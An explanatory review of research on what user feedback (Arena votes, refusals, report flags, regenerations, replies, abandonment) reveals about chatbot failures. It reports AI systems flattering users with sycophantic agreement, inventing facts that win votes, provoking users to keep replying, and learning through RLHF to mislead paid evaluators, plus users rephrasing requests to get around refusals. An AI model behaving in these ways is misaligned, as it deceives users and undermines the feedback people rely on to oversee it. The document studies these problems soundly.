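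In the WildChat and LMSYS logs, refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that preceded a complaint. This is consistent with Pasch's result, because he measured how often refusals lose, while the log study measured what share of disliked answers were refusals. Pasch's table implies that refusals account for roughly 2,800 of the 34,200 losses in the Arena, or 8%. The share is small even though voters punish refusals heavily, because refusals are rare and normal answers lose a third of the time.

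*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusal did not strongly distinguish the answers people chose from those they rejected. This may also be because refusals were rare, since even a very unpopular feature accounts for few of the choices in a dataset if it seldom appears.

A refusal is also easier to dislike in the Arena, because visitors can see the other model's answer next to it. A WildChat user who reads "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether any other chatbot would have helped. The Arena also prompts every visitor to vote, while an ordinary chat contains a complaint only if the user bothers to type one. The questions differ too, because some Arena visitors are testing what a model will refuse.

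Some refused users leave without complaining. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated how many by using the randomness in model output, which means the same model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. For example, Vicuna-13B received the same request for a violent gangster's speech in two conversations. The user left after the model refused in one, but wrote again after it complied in the other.

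Kireyev compared many such conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, all containing requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. He had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that users would write again, with drops ranging from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17.4 for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect.

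Koala-13B users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the estimate fell to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the content of the requests. The simple comparison exaggerates the effect of refusals because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does.

Users who keep writing after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. An analyst who treated another message as a sign of success would therefore count attempts to get around the refusal as successes.

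These estimates are valid only if nothing else about the matched requests affected both the refusal and what the user did next. Kireyev also warns against applying them to ordinary products, because both collections attract enthusiasts and testers. Even if the estimates are right, an effect of 3 to 17 points would explain only part of the shortage of complaints.

### Length and formatting

In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked higher in Chatbot Arena than models that many users considered better. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote distinctive lists with many line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too often.

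LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the site, tried to separate style from substance. The Arena's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance. LMSYS added four measures of style, each with its own coefficient γ:

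P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The first measure, z₁, starts from the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The other three measures do the same for the number of lists, headers and pieces of bold text. LMSYS then normalised all four to put them on a common scale. The regression estimates all the strengths and coefficients together, and the new strengths give a ranking that takes style into account.

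| What the regression controlled for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all the variables, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalised scale has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model, since σ(0.249) is 0.56. A one-unit increase in lists raises the chance to only 51%. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more of them.

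GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th after the adjustment, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini only to 8th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th. A style feature with a small average coefficient can still have a large effect on the rank of a model with an unusual style.

The coefficients show that longer answers tend to win more often than the strength of their models would predict, but not that voters prefer length for its own sake. A long answer to a maths problem may win because it explains the steps. LMSYS acknowledges that its regression can't separate that benefit from length, so controlling for length could take away credit a model deserves. The regression also had no term for refusals, which are often short, so some of the apparent effect of length may be dislike of refusals. Pasch controlled for both length and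 refusals and still found a large penalty for refusing. To settle whether length itself matters, researchers would need to show voters versions of the same answer that differ only in length or formatting. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials.

Arena has since added a similar control for sentiment, meaning how positive an answer sounds. It gives the same warning about the sentiment control, because positive answers may also be better. Arena still publishes style-controlled scores for text models.

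Companies have a reason to care about these preferences. In April 2025, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it entered was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena then added the publicly released version and changed its rules. Style control can reduce the advantage from length and formatting, but a company can also train a model towards tastes the regression doesn't measure.

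### Answers that contradict the voter

One such taste is for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. They also found that people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed a mistake to a correct one. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. The first result alone would be weak evidence of it, because an answer that agrees with a well-informed user is usually right.

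There is little direct evidence that Arena voters vote against answers that contradict them. Pasch labelled refusals and LMSYS measured style, but neither recorded whether an answer contradicted the voter. Recording this would require questions that reveal a voter's belief, such as "Since Sydney is the capital of Australia, which ministries are there?", and an independent check of that belief. Researchers could then count how often an answer that corrects the voter loses to one that lists the ministries.

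Models differ enough to supply such pairs. Arena describes a test, BullshitBench, that asks models questions based on nonsensical premises. Among more than 80 models, the share of questions on which a model clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91%. The test scores the models' answers but does not measure which ones visitors would have voted for.

Votes on questions of opinion are harder to study than votes on questions of fact. Voters on both sides of the gun control debate might prefer an answer that supports their own position to a balanced one. Fact-checking the answers would not settle whether those votes were mistaken.

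### A correct refusal that loses

Suppose a visitor asks for yesterday's closing price of gold. Neither model has access to current data. Model A replies, "I can't look up current prices." Model B writes three paragraphs about the gold market, with a bulleted list and an invented price. The visitor wanted a number, so they vote for B.

| | What the vote records | What a failure analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
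| Model A's answer | Lost | Sound, but could have suggested where to find the price |
| Model B's answer | Won | Failure: invented a price |

If the analyst counts losing answers as failures, this vote produces a false alarm for A and a missed failure for B. Style control doesn't correct either error, because the regression has no data on the price of gold. It would only attribute part of B's win to length and formatting, and so give model B less credit in the ranking.

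Experiments suggest such votes are plausible. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Model A might therefore have lost by less if it had explained why it couldn't give the price. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, people and language models compared deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical.

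Nobody knows how often this happens in the Arena. Technical refusals won only 13% of their contests with normal answers, but Pasch did not check whether the normal answers were true. An analyst could check the facts in the answers that beat technical refusals. Some will be from models that had the right information, and others will be inventions like model B's, which a search of losing answers would miss.

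## Reports, regenerations and replies in two social chatbots

Conversations with social chatbots, which people use for company or entertainment, contain fewer checkable claims, such as the price of gold, so the companies that run them have relied heavily on users' reactions. Two of these companies, Meta and Chai Research, published detailed results. Meta opened a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and Chai Research reported in 2023 on tests in its companion app. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the failure rates are only of historical interest, but how users rated, retried and replied is still instructive.

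### What BlenderBot 3's users flagged

Adults in the United States could chat with BlenderBot 3 on a website and give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. Nonsense and factual errors shared an option, so the flags cannot show how often users noticed a false statement.

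A few days after the launch, Meta AI's blog post *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. The shares had changed little by mid-November. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that users had by then flagged 0.10% of 2.76 million messages as inappropriate, 1.04% as nonsensical and 0.85% as off topic.

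The early figure of 0.11% amounts to about 290 messages. This low rate did little to reassure Meta, because the chatbot was already in the news for repeating antisemitic tropes and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election, as Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune. The percentage of messages flagged does not measure how bad the worst ones were.

It was also a large undercount. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) judge a sample of messages, with three people on each message and the majority deciding. They found 1.1% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged. The researchers also had crowdworkers judge messages that users had liked or flagged:

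| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 17.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 10.3% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% |
| Other | 5,195 | 29.5% |

These counts can be put into Bayes' rule, with the crowdworkers' verdicts as the standard. By that standard, 18% of messages were bad (the base rate). Users gave a thumbs-down to 5.8% of the bad messages (the recall) and 1.2% of the good ones. About 51% of thumbs-down fell on bad messages (the precision). A message with a thumbs-down was therefore nearly three times as likely to be bad as the average message, but more than nine in ten bad messages received no thumbs-down.

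The precision depends on how the correct label is decided. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the technical report, includes an earlier comparison in which crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes. That test used a smaller version of the model and counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. A majority rule is stricter, which probably explains much of the drop from 79% to 51%. The reasons users chose were also unreliable. Crowdworkers labeled 73% of the smaller model's bad messages off topic and 27% nonsensical, while users divided their flags much more evenly.

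Users who tried to provoke the chatbot reported few of its offensive replies. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which applied to about a quarter of conversations. Crowdworkers found 2.4% of the chatbot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in the others. Yet users flagged 0.10% as inappropriate in both groups. Users who provoke a chatbot into insulting them presumably have little reason to report it. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a later study of companion chatbots, similarly reports that users overwhelmingly started the harmful exchanges and that the chatbots matched them in later turns.

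### Discounting trolls and careless raters

A company that trains on flags also has to account for users who flag falsely. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) called such users trolls and tested ways of discounting them. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users unreliable. A standard troll flipped 80% of the labels. A lazy troll labelled at random, as a careless rater might. A "gaslight troll" submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and marked them all safe.

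The methods all begin by looking for labels that conflict with the general pattern. The researchers split the labelled messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for each part, until every user's label had a prediction to compare it with.

The simplest method removes each label that conflicts with the corresponding prediction. A second method calculates how often each user's labels conflict with the predictions and removes all labels from users whose rate is above a threshold. A third removes all labels from those users, then any conflicting labels from everyone else. The researchers then trained a final classifier on the remaining labels.

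A fourth method gives each label a trust score that also depends on the user's record:

score = αf + (1 − α)g

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users give the same label, to which the classifier assigns a probability of 40% in both cases. If the first user's other labels average 90% and the second user's average 20%, the scores are 65% and 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, the method would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

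The final classifiers made the following share of errors on a clean test set:

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove conflicting labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove conflicting users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

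Using each user's record helped most against standard trolls, because people who gave one false label tended to give more. Removing all of a user's labels discarded too many good ones, since even a standard troll labelled a fifth of the messages correctly. The best method caught 83% of the standard trolls' false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false.

All four methods made results worse with gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. The weakness is realistic, because the LMSYS users who praised models for continuing with harmful tasks left much the same kind of label, even if they did not intend to mislead anyone.

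In Meta's own data, removing suspicious users improved a classifier only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on 94,428 thumbs from BlenderBot users, and it agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages. Removing users whose thumbs often conflicted with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. A classifier trained on only 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, although it had an advantage because other crowdworkers had labelled the test messages. The results still suggest that trolls caused only a small part of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers, unless the filter missed many of them. Most of the disagreement may have come from ordinary users with different standards.

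Such filters also risk ignoring well-informed users. If a historian flags wrong dates that everybody else accepts, her reports will often conflict with the predictions, and a company that trusts the majority may discard them along with reports from trolls.

### Report buttons in current chatbots

BlenderBot 3's feedback menu covered both irrelevant replies and offensive language but had no option for dangerous advice. A user who was told to take a harmful dose of a medicine could only label the advice incorrect, inappropriate or "other". More recent advice on feedback tools concentrates on persuading people to use them. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends telling users what they will gain from giving feedback and how the company will use it, and thanking them while admitting that the company may be unlikely to reply individually.

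*FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a more demanding reporting system. People first state whether their report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the system blocks the standard form and gives special guidance. They then state whether harm has already occurred and whether somebody with malicious intent could exploit the flaw. Their answers determine which of four forms they see, for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. This helps the recipient begin triage, which means sorting reports by cause and severity to decide which need investigation. But a teenager upset by a chatbot's reply is less likely to complete such a form than to press a button, so the two methods will probably draw reports from different people about different problems.

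No major chatbot provider appears to publish the share of user reports that its reviewers uphold, and there is little public evidence on who files them. The closest figure comes from BlenderBot 3, but it is a poor guide to current report buttons. Crowdworkers judged 54% of the messages flagged as inappropriate to be bad, though not necessarily inappropriate. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), which covers BlenderBot among others, notes that design is likely to affect whether users give feedback, so a different button or menu may attract different complaints.

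### Training on whether and how users replied

Most BlenderBot users never used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but nearly all of them typed replies. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used those replies to label 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages. In one version, a message counted as good if the user replied at all. Other versions required a reply of at least 5 words, at least 20 words, or at least 5 words with a suitable mood according to an automatic classifier.

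For each definition, the researchers trained a model to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would earn the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible responses and sent the one that the model scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these responses with the ordinary chatbot's and chose whichever was more sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 answered simple questions about whether the responses showed undesirable behaviour, and its answers matched the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time.

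| Reply the chatbot aimed for | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 words or more | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| Positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

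Only two signals, replies of at least 20 words and joyful replies, clearly improved the answers. The result for positive or neutral replies was borderline. Aiming for any reply brought no improvement, and the share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into replying once more. Aiming for long replies could also reward provocation, since a long reply can be a tirade, but the 20-word version was no more controversial than the ordinary chatbot.

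The behaviour figures come from 200 responses per version, so the rise in unfriendly responses from 9% to 12.5% is only seven responses and could easily be chance. The fall in controversial responses from 34 to 17 when the chatbot aimed for joy is more convincing. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that this fall isn't purely a benefit, because a chatbot that avoids upsetting subjects may also avoid talking about an injustice or a bad day.

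Every version asked for information more often than the ordinary chatbot. This is an easy way to get a reply, since people tend to answer questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that curious questions from chatbots were associated with more engaged replies overall, though the effect varied between datasets. Questions help when the chatbot needs to know something, but a company that counts replies as approval will also reward pointless questions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's later work on training with a heart reaction, includes the criterion that a signal should be clearly positive or negative, which a bare reply does not meet.

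### Engagement as a label in Chai's app

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, turned three things these users did into labels:

- *Conversation length.* An answer was good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. If that number was two, the last two answers in a conversation counted as bad and all the earlier ones as good.
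- *Regeneration.* An answer was bad if the user asked for another version at least once, and good otherwise.
- *Ratings.* The app asked users to rate 5% of answers from one to four stars, and the researchers tried different minimum ratings for a good answer.

The first rule assumes that people leave because the last few answers bored them, but they may also leave for unrelated reasons, such as reaching their bus stop. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that users of a general-purpose chatbot may leave because their question has been answered. Even in Chai's app, conversation length depended on more than the text. When the researchers delayed each answer by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and with a two-second delay they became 6% shorter.

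The researchers trained reward models to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, some users got this system and others got the same chatbot without a reward model. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of answers regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
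|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These changes are all relative to the plain chatbot, so a rise of 24.7% does not mean that another quarter of all users stayed. The model trained on continued conversations lengthened them most, as one would expect. The model trained on regenerations barely lengthened chats but had about twice the effect on whether people came back. Some answers evidently kept a conversation going without giving people much reason to return. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points each and come from a single test, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The paper also shows signs of being an unfinished draft, including the letter X in place of some results.

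Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the answers they rated and one star to 1.6%. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Models trained to predict at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened them by about 9%. The rare low ratings seem to have provided most of the information, perhaps because many users give four stars to any acceptable answer.

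These experiments show that the labels can increase engagement, but not that they find failures. If a character told a lonely user that her friends were jealous of her and she enjoyed hearing it, length, regenerations and retention would all look good. Pang and colleagues cite Chai's work and argue that optimising for engagement can have harmful side effects. Their own results partly support this.

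### What a regeneration means when answers vary at random

Irvine and colleagues treated every regenerated answer as unsatisfactory, which is a strong assumption for an app full of stories. If the chatbot writes a scene in which a detective accuses the butler, the user may regenerate it because the butler died in the previous scene (a fault), because she would prefer the gardener to be guilty (taste), or because she wonders what else the detective might say (curiosity). The chatbot's wording is partly random, so regenerating is an easy way to explore alternatives, and exploring is more rewarding in fiction than in a tax calculation.

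Typed requests for another attempt have the same ambiguity. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of what it classes as retries without feedback. One user asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then repeated the request with the word "Best" added, which the researchers took as a sign of dissatisfaction. Another asked for 20 ideas for summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then simply for 20 more. The last request could equally have come from someone who liked the list and wanted more.

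Kireyev used this randomness to study refusals, and it could also help separate these motives. Suppose thousands of users send the same opening message to the same pirate character, and the chatbot sometimes replies with a treasure map and sometimes with a sword fight. If users regenerate 10% of each kind of reply, they are probably exploring, or the two replies are equally good or bad. If they regenerate 10% of the maps and 30% of the sword fights, something about the sword fights accounts for the extra 20 points. Someone would still have to read the sword fights to find out whether they contain errors or users prefer maps.

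Chai's results are some evidence that users don't regenerate answers only out of curiosity. If users had pressed the button regardless of the answer, a model trained on their choices could not have learned which answers to avoid, and users would not have come back more often. But that model reduced regenerations by only 7.9%, slightly less than the model trained on continued conversations did. Many of the remaining regenerations may have come from users exploring or following their own tastes, though a better reward model, or a choice of more than four answers, might have prevented more of them.

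A company could learn more from what users do after regenerating an answer. Someone who regenerates once and continues from the new version has shown a preference for it, while someone who goes through eight versions and returns to the first was probably browsing. Chai labels the first answer a failure in both cases. ChatGPT's 2023 question about whether the new answer was better could have distinguished the two cases, but only for users who replied.

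## Unreported failures and abandoned conversations in WildChat

Complaints, regenerations and replies all require the user to do something. In most WildChat conversations, the user sent one message, got an answer and did nothing further that was logged. To find out how many failures pass without a reaction, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof used language models to check the answers for failures, whether or not the user had complained, in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*.

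The models labeled 62,557 of 100,000 English conversations as containing failures. In 12% of those, the user visibly reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot. In 79%, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and the other 9% were mixed. If the labels are right, even a perfect search for complaints would find at most 21% of the conversations with failures.

### How the models labelled failures

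In the first of two labelling stages, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) separately tagged each conversation with signs of trouble, such as drifting off topic or delivering more than the user asked for. They had developed the tagging instructions over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to decide whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which of eight types any invisible failure belonged to. Three of the types were much more common than the rest.

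In a *walkaway*, the conversation ends with the user's problem unsolved and the user doesn't object. For example, a parent might ask for a packing list for a camping trip with a baby, get a list that covers only adults, and not reply.

In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different request. One conversation in the paper fits, although the researchers use it to make another point. A user wanted 75-word directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a staff learning group. The chatbot wrote generic directions that exceeded the limit, and did not ask which subject or age group the staff taught.

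In a *confidence trap*, the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In the researchers' example, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the chatbot named Baltimore. The user then asked for the number of homicides in Baltimore (348) and in Chicago (492). When the user finally asked which city had the most homicides, the chatbot said Chicago.

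This example also shows that the labels can be debatable. The labelling model marked the first answer as having no hedging, but the answer's second sentence included a caveat that crime statistics vary by source. The user's last question nearly repeats the first, so the user may well have noticed the contradiction. The conversation counts as an invisible failure because the user never mentioned it.

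### How far to trust the 79%

About 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so their logs can't contain a reaction to the answer, and any failure in them is invisible by definition. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is a better guide to how often users let a failure pass, but it is also biased because it includes users who wrote again to complain and leaves out those who gave up after the first answer.

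An earlier version of the paper used a different method on the same collection, and the two versions disagree about almost everything except the headline:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Labelled by | One Claude model | Three models, then Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Conversations with a failure | 18% | 63% |
| Invisible share of failures | 78% | 79% |
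| Invisible share in longer conversations | 55% | 50% |
| Most common invisible type | Drifting away from the request | Walkaway |

The failure rate rose from 18% to 63% because the method changed, so neither figure reliably measures how often ChatGPT failed. The earlier version counted only conversations in which the chatbot had failed to do what the user asked. It was probably too lenient, because its "acceptable" conversations included a business analysis with invented citations. The current version counts any conversation in which the models detect a sign of failure, so it probably includes minor faults that few users would mention. Walkaways were 5.9% of failures in the earlier version and are the most common invisible type in the current one, so that category seems especially sensitive to the method.

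The close match between 78% and 79% provides limited reassurance because one-message conversations made up a similar majority of both samples, and their failures are invisible whatever method the researchers use.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that the labels are correct. In one conversation, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave, and the chatbot said that they generally would. Claude Opus flagged the answer for leaving out a minimum period of employment. If Opus is wrong about the rule, a sound answer has been counted as a failure, and another model trained on similar text could agree because it makes the same mistake. Checking the label would require someone who knows Swedish employment law.

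For the earlier version, the two researchers each read 100 conversations, but with the model's analysis alongside, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. They also had GPT-5.2 label 2,000 conversations. It put far more failures in the catch-all "mystery" category, and they concluded that it was worse at the task. They may be right, but a fairer test would have had people label the conversations without seeing any model's labels.

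The sample excluded adversarial conversations and those that consisted of an immediate refusal, so it provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, which may drive many users away. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, an AI company (Potts is also at Stanford), and they recommend their categories to companies that monitor chatbots. They may therefore have an interest in showing that ordinary monitoring misses a lot. They have published their data and code, so others can relabel the conversations.

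WildChat itself is another source of doubt. For a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. Of the 26,958 conversations, 4,335 used variants of one viral prompt for getting ChatGPT to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. All of these date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The instructions often didn't match what the user had specified, but someone who pastes bad instructions into Midjourney sees the wrong picture there and has little reason to go back and tell ChatGPT. The main study covers much of the same period and probably contains many of these conversations too.

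### The same requests with newer models

The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers tested whether newer models fail in the same way. They took 2,000 one-message conversations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the original requests. Under the same labelling method, 41.7% of the original answers failed, compared with under 10% for the newer models.

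In the rerun, the failure rate fell by more than three quarters, a much larger improvement than the earlier version of the paper had predicted. For that version, Claude Opus reviewed 1,044 failures and attributed 91% of them at least partly to how the chatbot and user interacted, such as the chatbot guessing what the user meant instead of asking. The researchers estimated that 94% of those failures would persist with a more capable model.

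The improvement was uneven. None of Claude Sonnet's answers drifted off topic, compared with 74 of the originals. It failed to ask a needed question in 434 cases, down from 790, but gave more than the user had asked for in 558, up from 344. Tags for malfunctions also rose, from 30 to 69. The researchers suggest that users may now expect more of AI, but the rerun used the original requests, so changing expectations can't explain the rise.

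Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, and walkaways were again among the most common types. But no user ever saw the new answers, so nobody could have reacted to them or left because of them. For a one-message conversation, the walkaway label therefore seems to mean only that a model classified the answer as inadequate.

The drop from 41.7% to under 10% may also be overstated. Claude Opus 4.6 made the final judgement on its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it is likely to miss errors that it would make itself. It had an advantage in judging the original answers because it was much more capable than the models that wrote them.

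The rerun covered only one-message conversations, so it is not comparable with the 63% failure rate for all conversations. The 41.7% rate also fits poorly with that overall rate. If 41.7% of the one-message conversations in the main sample contained a failure, about 98% of the longer ones would have to contain one for the total to reach 63%. The 2,000 conversations came from a set used to develop the labelling instructions and may not have been typical.

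### Why users stay silent

Some users don't react because they can't see the error. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where running the code often exposes a mistake. Creative writing was most strongly associated with silent mismatches.

Experience with chatbots also seems to affect how visible failures are. In the follow-up on fluency, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated users' skill from their conversations. After removing the Midjourney prompts and another unusual group, the researchers found failures in 24% of conversations with the least fluent users and 64% of those with the most fluent, who attempted harder tasks. Only 12% of the failures were visible among the least fluent users, compared with 59% among the most fluent. A company that counted only visible failures would therefore find about 29 per 1,000 conversations with the least fluent users and 378 per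 1,000 with the most fluent, a 13-fold difference, although the actual failure rates differed less than threefold.

Part of this difference comes from how the study defined fluency. The rating model counted repeatedly refining the chatbot's answers as evidence of fluency and passively accepting them as evidence against it, so users who objected to a bad answer were more likely to count as fluent. Fluency still predicted visible failures after the researchers controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but the circularity remains because the fluency ratings and the failure labels came from the same conversations.

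Even people paid to find errors miss many of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people approve of.

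Wen and colleagues compared small models before and after such training. They measured how often the evaluators approved of answers overall, and how often they accepted wrong answers as correct:

| What the training rewarded | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those human judges had accepted | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
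| Answers like those that won Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

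Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models did not receive the passages at all, so they could reward answers only for sounding right, and the training had little chance of making answers more accurate. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

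When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the text. They tested only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

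The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes errors harder to spot. The figures from before training are more useful, because they show how many errors people accepted when they were paid to look. The reading task was hard because each passage was about 5,000 tokens long. Evaluators chose between two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. But most chatbot users have no passage to check against and no bonus for catching a mistake.

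Other users see the error and don't care. If a summary runs to 100 words instead of 50, deleting a sentence may be easier than asking again. Others find out too late, like a gardener who follows bad advice about when to plant garlic and discovers the mistake at harvest, months after closing the chat.

### When leaving means the answer was enough

Search companies had to interpret abandonment before chatbot companies did. A person who searches the web and clicks on nothing may have found the results useless, or may have read the answer, such as a museum's opening hours, on the results page itself. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called the second case good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, and estimated how common it was on computers and phones. For *Leaving So Soon?* (2012), researchers asked people why they had abandoned searches, both at the time and afterwards.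 Satisfaction was a common reason, and one abandonment in five had nothing to do with whether the person was satisfied.

Good abandonment is probably even more common with chatbots, because a chatbot usually tries to give a complete answer instead of a list of places to look. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of conversations with social chatbots for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the set, and more often in long ones. Since most conversations even with social chatbots end without a goodbye, it is unsurprising when a conversation with a spreadsheet assistant does too.

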